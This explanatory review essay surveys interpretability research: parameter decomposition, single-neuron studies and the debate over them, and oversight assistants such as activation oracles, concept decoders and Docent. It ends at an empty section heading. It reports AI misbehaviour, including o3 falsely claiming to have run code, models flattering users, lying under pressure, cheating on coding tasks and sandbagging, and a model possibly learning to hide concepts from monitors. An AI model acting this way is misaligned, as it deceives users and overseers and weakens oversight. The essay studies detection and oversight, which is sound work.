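Bloom, Lin and other grant recipients built their tools around sparse autoencoders, which describe a model's activations with a large dictionary of features. Since 2025, researchers at Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce have developed two methods that don't use a dictionary. Some split the model's weights into small pieces and work out which pieces the model needs to process each input. Others have gone back to studying single neurons, which much of the field had given up on.

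### From activations to weights

A feature dictionary describes what a model represents at some point in its computation, but not how the weights compute it. The features also depend on the size of the dictionary. In a larger one, "Texas" might split into separate features for Texan cities and Texan history, making it hard to tell which of these the model really uses.

Lee Sharkey had written one of the first papers on sparse autoencoders with Logan Smith and others, but he and colleagues at Apollo started from the weights instead. A network's weights are arranged in tables called matrices, which each turn one list of numbers into another. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) treated all the weights as one long list and looked for *components*, lists of the same length that add up to the original. Ideally, each component is one mechanism. Their example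 is a network that has stored the fact that the sky is blue, perhaps across many neurons in several layers. If one component holds this fact, deleting that component should change the output only when the network needs the fact.

Their method is called attribution-based parameter decomposition. For each input, the researchers run the original network and estimate how much every component contributes to the output. The estimate uses gradients, which measure how much the output would change if a component changed slightly. They then keep the k components with the highest estimates, run the network with only those, and compare the two outputs. Training adjusts the components to reduce a weighted sum of three penalties:

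loss = faithfulness + minimality + simplicity

The faithfulness term is the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of all components. The minimality term is the difference between the original output and the output from the k chosen components. The simplicity term grows when a component spans more layers or has matrices of higher *rank*, which is roughly the number of independent operations a matrix performs.

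Braun's team tested this on three toy networks, small enough that they thought they knew the right answer. The first squeezes five inputs into two internal numbers and then has to rebuild the inputs from them. Each input uses its own column of the weight matrix, so a good method should return those columns. The components pointed in almost exactly the right directions but were about a tenth too short. The second network has to compute 100 functions with only 50 neurons, so each function can't have its own neuron. The method still found one component for each function. The third network spreads the same kind of computation over two layers, and the results were similar but messier.

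The method could not scale to larger networks because each component takes up as much memory as the whole network. Someone has to choose k in advance, and the method worked only for a narrow range of settings. Gradients can also be poor estimates of what a component does.

### Switching pieces off at random

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) replaced the large components with much smaller pieces. Each piece is a *rank-one* matrix, a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. It responds to one pattern in its input and produces one pattern in its output. For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a full-size component takes a million numbers to specify, while a rank-one piece takes 2,000.

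A 2-by-2 matrix is enough to show how the method works. Here are two ways to split the same matrix into rank-one pieces:

```
By column:   | 3  1 |   =   | 3  0 |   +   | 0  1 |
             | 1  2 |       | 1  0 |       | 0  2 |
                                A              B

By row:      | 3  1 |   =   | 3  1 |   +   | 0  0 |
             | 1  2 |       | 0  0 |       | 1  2 |
                                C              D
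```

Both splits add up to the original, so we can't use faithfulness to choose between them. But suppose most inputs look like (1, 0) or (0, 1), with only one number above zero. The full matrix turns (1, 0) into (3, 1). Piece A does this alone, and piece B contributes nothing. In the row split, C supplies the 3 and D supplies the 1, so the network needs both.

During training, a small helper network predicts the importance q of each piece for each input, on a scale from 0 to 1. The method then draws a random number r between 0 and 1 and multiplies the piece by

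q + (1 − q) × r

A piece with importance q = 1 stays fully on, while a piece with q = 0 can be anywhere between off and on, and the output should be right in every case. For the input (1, 0) with r = 0.4, if A has importance 1 and B has importance 0, the weights become A + 0.4B and the output is still (3, 1). If C has importance 1 and D has importance 0, the output is (3, 0.4), a squared error of 0.36. Training can remove this error by raising D's importance to 1, but it also penalises importance. The row split's penalty is then twice the column split's, and training therefore favours the column split.

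The random settings also catch pieces that cancel out. Suppose a decomposition contained an extra piece E and its opposite, −E. Switching both off together changes nothing, so a simpler test would miss them. Random settings might leave E at 0.9 and −E at 0.2, and the remaining 0.7E would change the output wherever E has any effect.

The full loss has four terms:

loss = weight error + β₁ × random error + β₂ × layer error + β₃ × importance

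- The weight error is the average squared difference between the original matrices and the sums of their pieces.
- The random error is the difference between the original output and the output with randomly weakened pieces.
- The layer error is the same difference with the pieces of only one layer weakened at a time, which makes training less noisy.
- The importance term adds up qᵖ over all the pieces, where p is a positive number that the researchers choose. With p = 1, the input (1, 0) costs 1 in the column split and 2 in the row split.

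The researchers also choose the β values. If β₃ is too small, a single input switches on many pieces. If it is too large, the importance values shrink and the errors grow.

Bushnaq and colleagues got cleaner results on the toy networks than before, with less tuning. In the table, a direction score of 1 means the pieces point exactly the same way as the true columns, and a length score of 1 means they are equally long.

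| Toy network | Attribution-based: direction | Attribution-based: length | Stochastic: direction | Stochastic: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs, 2 internal numbers | 0.998 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| 40 inputs, 10 internal numbers | 0.996 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.010 |
| 5 inputs, 2 internal numbers, extra matrix | Failed | Failed | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| 40 inputs, 10 internal numbers, extra matrix | Failed | Failed | 1.000 | 1.031 |

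The extra matrix outputs its input unchanged. A feature dictionary could split this step into more and more features as the dictionary grows. The stochastic method correctly found two pieces for the matrix in the smaller network, however many spare pieces were available.

The network with 100 functions and 50 neurons is a less convincing test. Braun's team had split its output matrix into 100 components, one for each function. Bushnaq's team found 50 pieces that switch on together, in effect one large component, and concluded that the earlier answer was wrong because of a badly chosen k. But they say they had been unsure which answer to expect, so this matrix can't show that the method recovers a known answer. In a comment on the LessWrong post about *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, a reader said later work had shown that this toy network exploits noise from matrices that stay fixed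 during training, which isn't how real models work, and doesn't pack extra computations into its neurons at all.

### A small language model

The next step was to take apart a real but tiny language model. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained a four-layer model with 67 million parameters and split its 24 main weight matrices into 38,912 rank-one pieces. Llama 3.1 8B, the model in the Dallas example, is about 120 times larger.

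Random settings rarely hit on the worst combination, so the team added an adversary, a search for the settings of supposedly unneeded pieces that damage the output most. They also added a penalty for pieces that many inputs use, because one rank-one piece can end up doing two unrelated jobs. The new loss was

loss = β₁ × worst-case error + β₂ × random error + β₃ × importance + β₄ × frequency + β₅ × leftover weights

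where the leftover weights are whatever the pieces fail to reproduce.

About 10,000 of the pieces stayed in use after training, and the model needed an average of 205 of them, or 2%, at each position in a text. That is few by the standards of the field, but the model predicts text less well when it runs on those pieces alone. The original model has a prediction loss of 2.71, where lower is better. The loss was 2.72 with all the pieces on and 2.94 with only the needed ones on, about what the original model had reached after 12% of its training. The needed pieces therefore leave out a good deal of what the model learned in the other 88%. The team points out that a sparse autoencoder for just one layer of GPT-4 did about as badly on this measure, though such comparisons between different models are rough.

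The adversary did more damage. After 20 steps of searching for harmful settings, the model still produced partly sensible text, but after 160 steps its predictions had moved more than a third of the way towards those of a model with all its weight matrices deleted. The researchers don't think a decomposition should withstand every attack, but the result means some "unneeded" pieces matter a great deal in combination.

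Bushnaq and colleagues also compared their pieces with *transcoders*, dictionaries that imitate what a layer computes. With each method's usual training, the pieces gave better predictions for the same number of active parts. When the team trained both methods towards the same goals, the pieces no longer had a clear lead, although they did better when the test differed from the training goal. The method also works on attention layers, which move information between words and where dictionaries have had limited success. The team also used the pieces to rewrite by hand how the model predicts emoticons.

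In the post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers call the approach "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. A commenter on the post doubted this because transformers, the networks behind language models, don't seem very sparse. In the 2-by-2 example, if most inputs looked like (1, 1) or (2, 3), both splits would need both pieces, and the method would have little basis for choosing between them. The results so far don't settle this for large models. Vigouroux and Sharkey, in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, also call scaling up "costly and risky". They propose looking only for the pieces that handle chosen inputs and leaving everything else in one large component. They used this on a small transformer to extract a submodel that handles only CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages.

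### Back to single neurons

Parameter decomposition is based on the belief that neurons are the wrong units for analysing a network, usually because networks seem to spread each feature over many neurons, which researchers call *superposition*. If they do, there is little point in asking what a single neuron does. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread argued that superposition can arise naturally in training when each useful feature is rare in the data.

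Arora and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had not tested neurons fairly. In each layer of Llama, a matrix mixes the neurons' activations into the list of numbers that the layer passes on. Earlier comparisons between neurons and sparse autoencoders had used this mixed list. When Arora's team used the activations from before the mixing, the circuits they needed for verb agreement were about 100 times smaller.

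That still left a gap, which the team closed by changing how they scored each neuron's contribution. The common method averages gradients over many slightly different versions of the input, ten in their setup. They instead froze the network's nonlinear steps at the values they take on the actual input, so that a single gradient was enough:

score = activation × gradient

When a contrasting sentence is available, the method uses the change in activation between the two sentences instead of the activation itself. The researchers used 300 pairs of sentences, such as "The parents" and "The parent", to pick neurons, then tested the circuits in the original network on 40 other pairs. Neurons did as well as features from sparse autoencoders, with circuits of about the same size, and results from two Gemma models further supported this.

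For the Dallas question, the method returned 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which matched the groups Anthropic had found in Claude. Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting one "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital. This is good evidence about the 23 neurons, but the researchers chose them by hand, and it is unclear how many of the other 234 high-scoring neurons anyone could explain. The team says a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

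### Cammarata's essay and its critics

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by Cammarata in October 2026, makes a much broader claim. He had studied neurons at OpenAI in the early days of the field, when Inception v1 was the standard test case. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer made sense, and he and others came to blame superposition. He now blames flaws in the network's design, which overloaded the later layers, and weak tools, which made those layers seem harder to interpret than they were. In a network with later design improvements but the same size and training data, he finds that 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret.

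This comparison is the strongest part of his case. If the network had mixed unrelated things together because it was short of neurons, a better design of the same size shouldn't have fixed the problem so completely. But the result covers only one layer of an image model, and earlier work on the same network points the other way. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found additional curve detectors that weren't visible in single neurons. Cammarata says people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, though he labels the essay a "working hypothesis".

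The essay spread quickly, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. MIT Technology Review interviewed Cammarata and reported three objections, which *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* summarises. Chris Potts of Stanford thought the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly.

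Potts gave feedback on an early draft of the Transluce paper, so he isn't hostile to research on neurons. His complaint is about evidence, and better evidence could resolve it. Hilton's objection would still apply even if Cammarata were right about every neuron. A mechanic can know what each part of an engine is for and still not know why the engine stalls, and a large model has millions of parts. There is no agreed way to measure what percentage of a model people understand, so the 0.01% is best read as "almost nothing".

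Cammarata conceded that some readers had taken his claims too far. He said the good news had limits and was not a full solution, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. He also promised technical results on modern language models.

### Pruning 92% of the activations

Those results came three weeks later in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which argues that neurons in language models are sparse, easy to describe in a few words, and predictable. Curt Tigges came to Goodfire from Decode Research, and Cammarata is a co-author.

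The best-known number concerns sparsity. When the team pruned the weakest 92% of neuron activations, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model that sends each *token* (a word or part of a word) to a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. According to inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the chosen experts have 4,096 neurons in each layer, of which Tigges's team kept the 320 most active for each token:

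320 / 4,096 = 7.8%

The selection changes from token to token, so this doesn't mean that 92% of the neurons could be permanently deleted. One other expert, which the model uses on every token, stayed intact. If the loss started at 2.0, a 2.9% rise would add 0.058, and the model would typically give the correct next token about 6% less probability. The average can also hide rare cases of severe damage.

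To see whether the finding holds more widely, inneratom-ai ran the same kind of test on 23 open models and measured how many neurons each one needs if its loss may rise by 2.9%. The smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed 37.9% of its neurons for each token, and the largest needed 21.5%. Unlike the Qwen model, the Gemma 3 models use all their neurons on every token, and one can prune only 62 to 79% of them. The share of neurons needed fell with size in all four families of this kind, but the number needed rose. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. Whether larger models are "cleaner" therefore depends on the purpose. A smaller share is a sign of specialisation, but someone who wants to read a circuit has to deal with every neuron the model needs.

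To support the claim that neurons are easy to describe, Tigges's team looked at what each neuron does within circuits and grouped the cases into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, with exceptions such as a neuron for Colorado that is occasionally used for tornadoes. The team then had AI agents write descriptions and tested whether the descriptions predicted when a neuron is active, which is a stricter test than whether they sound plausible. But testingthewaters objected that the results depend on which texts the team used, and asked for tests on gibberish, on patterns a model has to learn within the prompt, and on prompts designed to get around its safety training. Unexpected behaviour is most likely in these cases, so descriptions that work only on ordinary text would be of limited use for safety.

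In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic reached similar conclusions in the same month by looking at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. A fact is usually spread over many neurons, but most of them represent something related to it.

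Nanda's doubt about the big picture depends partly on what neurons are good for. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested some practical uses in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models. Neurons are therefore useful and need no extra training, but so far these results support Nanda's view more than the excitement about the essay.

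Goodfire now backs two research programmes with conflicting starting points. Sharkey's group looks for mechanisms that are spread across neurons, while Cammarata and Tigges treat neurons as the natural parts of a network. The toy network with 100 functions and 50 neurons shows that a network can use the same neurons for several functions, but not that large language models do this often enough to matter. Running both methods on the same model and the same prompts would be a fairer test than either group's work alone. Arora and colleagues have similarly asked for every new paper on feature dictionaries to include a comparison with neurons.

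### What a methods paper can show about its makers

These papers are good evidence that independent organisations produce new methods and don't just apply those of the labs. They are dated and describe the methods in enough detail for others to repeat them. The parameter decomposition team and Transluce also released their code. Transluce's paper also compared circuit tracing using neurons with circuit tracing using a dictionary, which Anthropic's researchers had not reported.

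Author lists are a less reliable guide to who deserves credit. Bushnaq and Braun published the stochastic method under Goodfire's name but had done most of the work at Apollo. The 2026 paper on language models has four authors from Goodfire, three from MATS and one who was independent. Transluce shares credit for its paper with Stanford, and another group developed the same scoring method at the same time. Arora's team also relied on an open model from Meta and on dictionaries that others had trained.

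A paper also can't show what would have happened without it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers made neurons easier to interpret by training models with most of their weights set to zero, which made the models somewhat less capable. The labs were evidently looking for alternatives too, and may have tried others they never published. Later use by other people is better evidence of an organisation's influence. For instance, Shone and Dunlap looked up the "John" neuron in the automatic descriptions of Llama's neurons that Transluce had published in 2024, and found that the description of when it is active didn't mention John.

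## Experiments with AI systems that explain other AI systems

Transluce trained a language model to write the neuron descriptions that Shone and Dunlap consulted. Much of Transluce's later research has extended the idea from single neurons to whole models. It trains AI models, which it calls oversight assistants, to answer people's questions about other AI models. Arora's team had to sort the neurons for the Dallas question by hand. If oversight assistants work, an organisation that wants to understand a model better can spend more on computing instead of hiring more people for such work.

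### The case for specialised overseers

In *Oversight Assistants Turning Compute into Understanding* (January 2026), Transluce co-founder Jacob Steinhardt argues that people find it harder to spot models' mistakes as the models improve. General-purpose chatbots can help, but he expects them to become better than people at overseeing AI only once AI is better than people in general, which he considers too late. He therefore wants to train assistants that are superhuman at oversight but not at everything else.

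The plan relies on questions that are hard to answer but easy to check. Finding a prompt that makes a coding model insert malware into a user's program may take a long search, but anyone who has the prompt can run it and look at the code. Because a computer can do much of the checking, Transluce can automatically reward an assistant for correct answers, as developers already do when training models on mathematics and programming.

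An explainer model writes a description of a neuron, a second model uses it to predict when the neuron will be active, and the score depends on how well the predictions match the recorded activations. Transluce fine-tuned (further trained) a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on high-scoring descriptions, and it then did better than GPT-4, which is probably about ten times as large. Steinhardt takes this as direct evidence that skill at oversight can improve separately from general ability. If he is right, an organisation that can't afford to train a frontier model could still build a leading overseer. But the evidence comes from a narrow task in which the correct answers are activations that anyone can record.

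One reader of the essay suspected that the explainer had learned to tailor its descriptions to the model that scored them. Steinhardt replied that the score depends on real activations, but that a description could still score higher by suiting that model, and that this was probably happening. In spot checks by hand, the higher-scoring descriptions did seem better.

One commenter asked what happens when nobody can easily check the answer, for example when a model cheats in a way that fools expert programmers. The commenter also warned that a model trained against an overseer could learn to deceive it. Developers could avoid this by using overseers only for audits, but the commenter thought that would make the overseers less valuable. Steinhardt hopes that assistants can break complicated behaviour into simpler concepts that people can check. The neuron descriptions and the search for bad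 prompts don't test this hope, because their answers are easy to check.

### Predictive Concept Decoders

A neuron description covers one unit at a time, and someone still has to work out what all the active neurons together mean for the model's behaviour. Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, trained a system to do both jobs. Its *encoder* compresses the activations of the model under study into a short list of active concepts. Its *decoder* receives this list and a question in plain English, such as "Will the model name a city?", and has to answer without seeing the activations. In simplified form, the training objective is

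c = E(x)

loss = −log D(correct answer | question, c)

Here x is the activations, E is the encoder, c is the list of concepts, nearly all at zero, and D is the probability that the decoder gives to the correct answer. The loss is 0.22 when that probability is 80% and 2.30 when it is 10%. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together, so the encoder learns to pass on the information that helps the decoder answer correctly.

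*Predictive Concept Decoders* describes a system trained first on large amounts of ordinary text and then on questions and answers about a model's behaviour. Researchers can get the correct answers easily by running the model. The paper explains that earlier automated methods used hand-designed agents to propose hypotheses about a model's activations and test them one by one. Like a sparse autoencoder, the new system produces a short list of concepts, but it keeps those that help to predict behaviour rather than those that help to rebuild the activations. Predicting behaviour is closer to what an overseer wants to know.

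Huang and colleagues report that with more training, the answers became more accurate and the concepts easier to interpret. Steinhardt's bet depends on this pattern. The system also revealed things the model had hidden or failed to report. It could detect jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), secret hints the model had used, and concepts the researchers had implanted. Implanted concepts are an especially good test because the researchers know the right answer and can choose a concept that the surrounding text doesn't suggest.

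The short list makes the system easier to inspect, but people can still misread it because the decoder works with numbers and the labels are only for human readers. Suppose a concept labelled "Texas" is also active when a user sounds impatient. The decoder could use it to predict a short reply, and a reader of the list would wrongly conclude that Texas was relevant. Accurate predictions also don't show that a concept caused the behaviour, for the same reason that a successful probe doesn't. The long comment on Steinhardt's essay warned that a model trained to avoid unwanted concepts on the list might keep the behaviour and merely stop showing the concept.

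### Activation oracles

One day before Transluce published its decoders, Karvonen and colleagues posted a paper on *activation oracles*, a similar idea that does not use the short list. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. It is usually a copy of the model under study with a small set of extra trained weights.

To use an activation oracle, a researcher runs a text through the original model and copies the activations at some of its words. The oracle's prompt contains a placeholder for each of these words, and software adds the copied activations to the oracle's own at those positions. The researcher then asks the oracle a question in ordinary language. Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, a post about the same work, demonstrates this on a model trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it,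 as in the party game Taboo. The researchers ask the oracle for the word.

The training data include questions and answers about activations, classification tasks, and a task in which the oracle predicts the text around an activation. Data for the last task need no human labels, so they are easy to produce in bulk. Each added type of data improved the results. Karvonen's team tested the oracles on four tasks against other methods that read activations and methods that use only text. According to *Activation Oracles*, the best oracles matched or beat every method that reads activations on all four tasks, and the best method of any kind on three.

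Transluce then applied the method to much larger models in *Scaling Activation Oracles to Trillion-Parameter Models*, which its *Research* page dates to 20 August 2026. A trillion-parameter model is 125 times the size of the Llama model in the Dallas example. An overseer that works only on small models is of little use for the models most people talk to. Choi and colleagues, probably in the same project, also trained an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, to predict the model's behaviour and reconstruct the text given to the model.

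An oracle's accuracy depends on where in the network the activations come from. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) studied four oracles, including one for Qwen3.6-27B that the researchers trained themselves. In tests built around secret words, the paper reports that this oracle was 41% accurate with activations from three-quarters of the way through the network and 6% accurate with activations from halfway, even though it had trained on both depths. Someone who tested only the middle of the network might have concluded that there was no secret word to find.

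### Reading transcripts

Both designs need white-box access. An inspector can instead read what a model writes and does, which works on any model whose records the inspector can get. Transluce tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3 this way before its release and published the results in April 2025 as *Investigating Truthfulness in a Pre-Release o3 Model*. The model often claimed to have run code when it had no tool to do so, and when users challenged it, it tended to defend the claim with invented details. An outsider who knows which tools the model had can tell that such a claim is false, but the transcript doesn't show whether the model internally represented it as false.

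Agents produce far longer records than chatbots. Transluce built Docent for collections too large for anyone to read, which can contain 400 million tokens. A user starts with a vague concern, such as whether an agent games its tests, and Docent helps turn it into a precise question by showing examples from the records. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (Schwettmann, 2025), a talk by Transluce's other founder, describes the result as a rubric, a written set of criteria that a language model can apply to every transcript.

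In February 2026 Transluce used Docent to explain why OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored lower than its predecessor, GPT-5 Codex, on Terminal-Bench, which tests how well models carry out complex tasks by typing commands. GPT-5.1 Codex scored 36.9% on the official leaderboard, 6.5 points below GPT-5 Codex. Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) describes a rerun in which the gap was 11.4 points.

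The analysis began with tasks on which one model had failed and the other had succeeded. A language model compared more than 100 such pairs of runs and wrote a short paragraph explaining the failure in each pair. Docent then searched these paragraphs for patterns. GPT-5 Codex tended to make engineering mistakes, such as corrupting a file, while GPT-5.1 Codex often ran out of time during slow steps such as installing large software packages or cracking passwords. To test this, Transluce counted the timeouts and found that GPT-5.1 Codex had run out of time in 49% of its runs and GPT-5 Codex in 29%. The benchmark's instructions did not mention a time limit. On tasks where neither model ran out of time, GPT-5.1 Codex was ahead by 7 points. The investigation took less than an hour.

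The timeouts are a convincing explanation for the lower score, though Transluce says only that they "probably" explain it. The 7-point lead is weaker evidence that the newer model is better, because leaving out every task with a timeout changes the mix of tasks, probably in favour of quick ones. To find out which model does better with enough time, someone would have to rerun the benchmark with a longer limit. Telling both models about the existing limit would show whether GPT-5.1 Codex can choose faster methods when it needs to.

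Readers can accept the main finding without trusting Docent's paragraphs. The paragraphs were used to decide where to look, but the count of timeouts came from the records, which Transluce put online for others to copy. An explanation of activations is harder to confirm this way.

### Reading or guessing

If an oracle receives a model's activations at the word "Dallas" and answers that they represent Texas, it may have found an intermediate step in the model's reasoning. It may also have identified the word "Dallas" from the activations and supplied "Texas" from its own training. The answer is the same in both cases, but in the second it reveals only what anyone could learn by reading the prompt.

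*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* found that many of the oracles' apparent successes did not show insight into the model being studied. An oracle is trained mostly to predict text near an activation, so it can paraphrase that text instead of reporting anything deeper about the model, which the study calls *text inversion*. It can also sometimes answer from its own knowledge, since it is a capable language model. On safety questions unlike those in their training, the publicly released oracles for Qwen3 models often gave answers too vague to be wrong. When the researchers pressed for details, the oracles confidently made things up. A forum post about the study, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use*, names Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan as the supervisors.

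Nanda also co-wrote *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026), which tried to fix these problems. The team trained oracles on text that the model under study had written, improved the conversational data, supplied activations from more layers and changed the formula for inserting them. The oracles became much more convenient to use but only slightly more capable. The team also released AObench, a set of tests for oracles, because text inversion makes ordinary tests hard to interpret.

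Training can also cause an oracle to miss things. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) compares oracles that were trained in the same way on activations from either the unmodified Qwen3-8B or versions of it trained to play Taboo. The study reports blind spots for specific concepts, which is worrying for anyone who trains an oracle on the same model they suspect of hiding something.

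The best evidence that oracles do more than guess from the text is that they can recover information the text doesn't contain. Karvonen's team fine-tuned models to know invented biographies or to have harmful tendencies, and the oracles recovered some of this from activations on texts that didn't mention it, even though they had never been trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. The Taboo test is less conclusive if the activations come from a passage full of hints, because an oracle could reconstruct the hints and guess the word from them.

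Another way to test for guessing is to compare an oracle with a model that sees only the text. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), a study whose code Transluce hosts, includes this comparison for the Qwen3.6-27B oracle from Choi's team. The study mainly tests a different design, in which the model under study has a third role, the *observer*, besides user and assistant. The observer uses the same weights and can use all the computation behind the assistant's answer, but its training rewards only accurate statements about the assistant.

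The researchers made the observer's training data in two ways. First, they sampled five answers to the same prompt and had another model write questions about what the assistant typically does. Second, they gave the assistant a secret instruction, such as talking like a pirate, and trained the observer to describe the resulting trait without seeing the instruction. They then tested the observer on behaviours absent from its training, including flattering users, lying under pressure, cheating on coding tasks and falsely claiming to have run code.

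Each score is an AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random case of bad behaviour as more suspicious than a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Assistant with the observer's training but no separate role | 0.877 |
| Assistant trained to be honest in general | 0.864 |
| A different, more capable model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
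| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Assistant asked directly | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small with the observer's training | 0.684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super with the observer's training | 0.647 |

The oracle did slightly worse than a model that read the transcript but had no access to activations. This doesn't prove that the oracle was guessing, since it didn't have the full transcript and could have found things that the other model missed. But a developer trying to catch bad behaviour would have done better, on average, with an ordinary monitor.

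The last two rows are a more direct test of whether the observer was guessing. Inkling-Small and Nemotron 3 Super are larger than Qwen3.6-27B and learned from the same questions and answers, so if that training were enough to guess well, both should have scored close to the observer. Their low scores suggest that sharing weights with the assistant helps. However, both also scored far below the outside model in the fourth row, which had no special training. They may have been worse monitors to begin with, or the training may have harmed them, so the gap between them and the observer probably overstates the value of shared weights. Testing both models without the training would help to separate these explanations.

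The study's results are mixed on whether more computing improves understanding. The observer's score rose smoothly with the amount of data in its first stage of training. A second stage taught it to reason before answering, which made its reasoning about three times as long and raised its score in that mode from 0.719 to 0.823, but it still did better when it answered immediately. Part of this difference comes from the scoring, which uses a percentage the observer writes down when it reasons first and finer probabilities inside the model when it answers immediately. Some of the individual tests are also small, and the one on cheating has only 40 cases.

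### Answers that people can check

Some newer methods produce explanations that are harder to fake. In Anthropic's natural language autoencoders, a description scores badly if a second model can't rebuild the activation from it. But Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that the training doesn't directly reward faithful explanations, and a paraphrase of the nearby text could help to rebuild an activation. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers checked these cases with independent methods.

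Feng (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, presents a model that takes a pattern of activations and writes example texts that should produce it, instead of describing it. Anyone with access to the model the activations came from can run the texts through it and measure whether they do. The texts activated 89% of a set of sparse-autoencoder features that Feng's model hadn't seen in training. People still have to decide what the examples have in common, so their interpretation can be wrong even when every example produces the intended activations.

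Transluce's own answer is to make the assistant write a program. Steinhardt (2026), in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, proposes to turn every question about a model into an experiment that a computer can run. One of the examples is about sandbagging, which means deliberately doing worse than one can. In simplified form, the program is

```
choose a kind of task
write 20 tasks of that kind
A = average quality when the prompt is marked as a safety test
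B = average quality without the mark
print whether B − A is greater than 1.5
print the kind of task
```

Another language model judges the quality on a scale from 0 to 10. The program chooses the kind of task first but prints it last, after the result. An assistant trained to predict the next line of such printouts therefore has to work backwards from "the gap was large" to the kinds of task that probably caused it. This is *Bayesian inference*, which means updating the probability of each possible cause after seeing the result. Suppose the program chooses coding and translation equally often, and the gap is large in 20% of runs with coding and 5% of runs with translation. After a large gap, the probability that the task was coding is

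0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05) = 80%

If only one task in ten had been a coding task, the probability would be 0.020 / (0.020 + 0.045), or about 31%. The mix of inputs in the training data therefore affects the assistant's answers, and Steinhardt lists it as a risk that Transluce still has to deal with.

Transluce wants a language model to write about 100,000 such programs from descriptions of experiments in machine-learning papers. Running each on 10,000 inputs would give a billion training examples. Steinhardt argues that the data can't be wrong even if a program misrepresents its paper, because the printout always comes from running the program. But an accurate printout can still be misinterpreted. A model might do worse on a prompt marked as a safety test because the mark confuses it, and the program would still report a large gap. The finished assistant is supposed to explain why its program fits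 the question, and people would have to judge that explanation.

For rare behaviour, prediction alone is unlikely to find the right inputs, so a later stage of training would let the assistant reason and then propose prompts and responses. It would earn

reward = average of [log P(x) + log M(y | x) − log Q(x, y) + λ × judge]

The first term is higher for prompts x that look natural, and the second is higher for responses y that the model under study would be likely to give. Q is the probability that the assistant assigns to the pair, so subtracting its logarithm rewards variety. The judge checks whether the target behaviour is present, and λ sets how much that counts. In Steinhardt's hypothetical example, the assistant searches for prompts that make a model switch languages without being asked. A prompt that requests half the answer in Spanish fails because the model is then only following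 instructions, while a question about a grandmother's Spanish saying does better.

This design makes guessing much less of a problem for questions about behaviour. The assistant may guess from general knowledge that a model sandbags on coding tasks, but the guess is still useful if the program confirms it. The design helps less with questions about what a model believes or why it did something, unless someone can find an experiment whose result depends on the answer. Steinhardt conjectures that such an experiment exists for every well-defined question about oversight, and supports this with worked examples but no proof.

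Most of the numbers in Transluce's *Foundation Models for Oversight* are targets, and Steinhardt wrote down in advance what each stage should achieve.

| Stage | Training examples | Parameters of the assistant | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 10,000 | 1 to 8 billion | Steady progress on easy versions of a single task |
| 2 | About 100,000 | 8 to 30 billion | Training on about 100 tasks improves results on individual ones |
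| 3 | 1 to 10 million | 30 to 100 billion | Good results without extra training for the task at hand |

The second stage is the most important test of the bet. If training on a hundred tasks doesn't help with any one of them, Transluce would have to build a separate assistant for each kind of question, and extra computing power would produce much less understanding than Steinhardt hopes.

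## Training a model on its own internal signals: the experiment and the dispute

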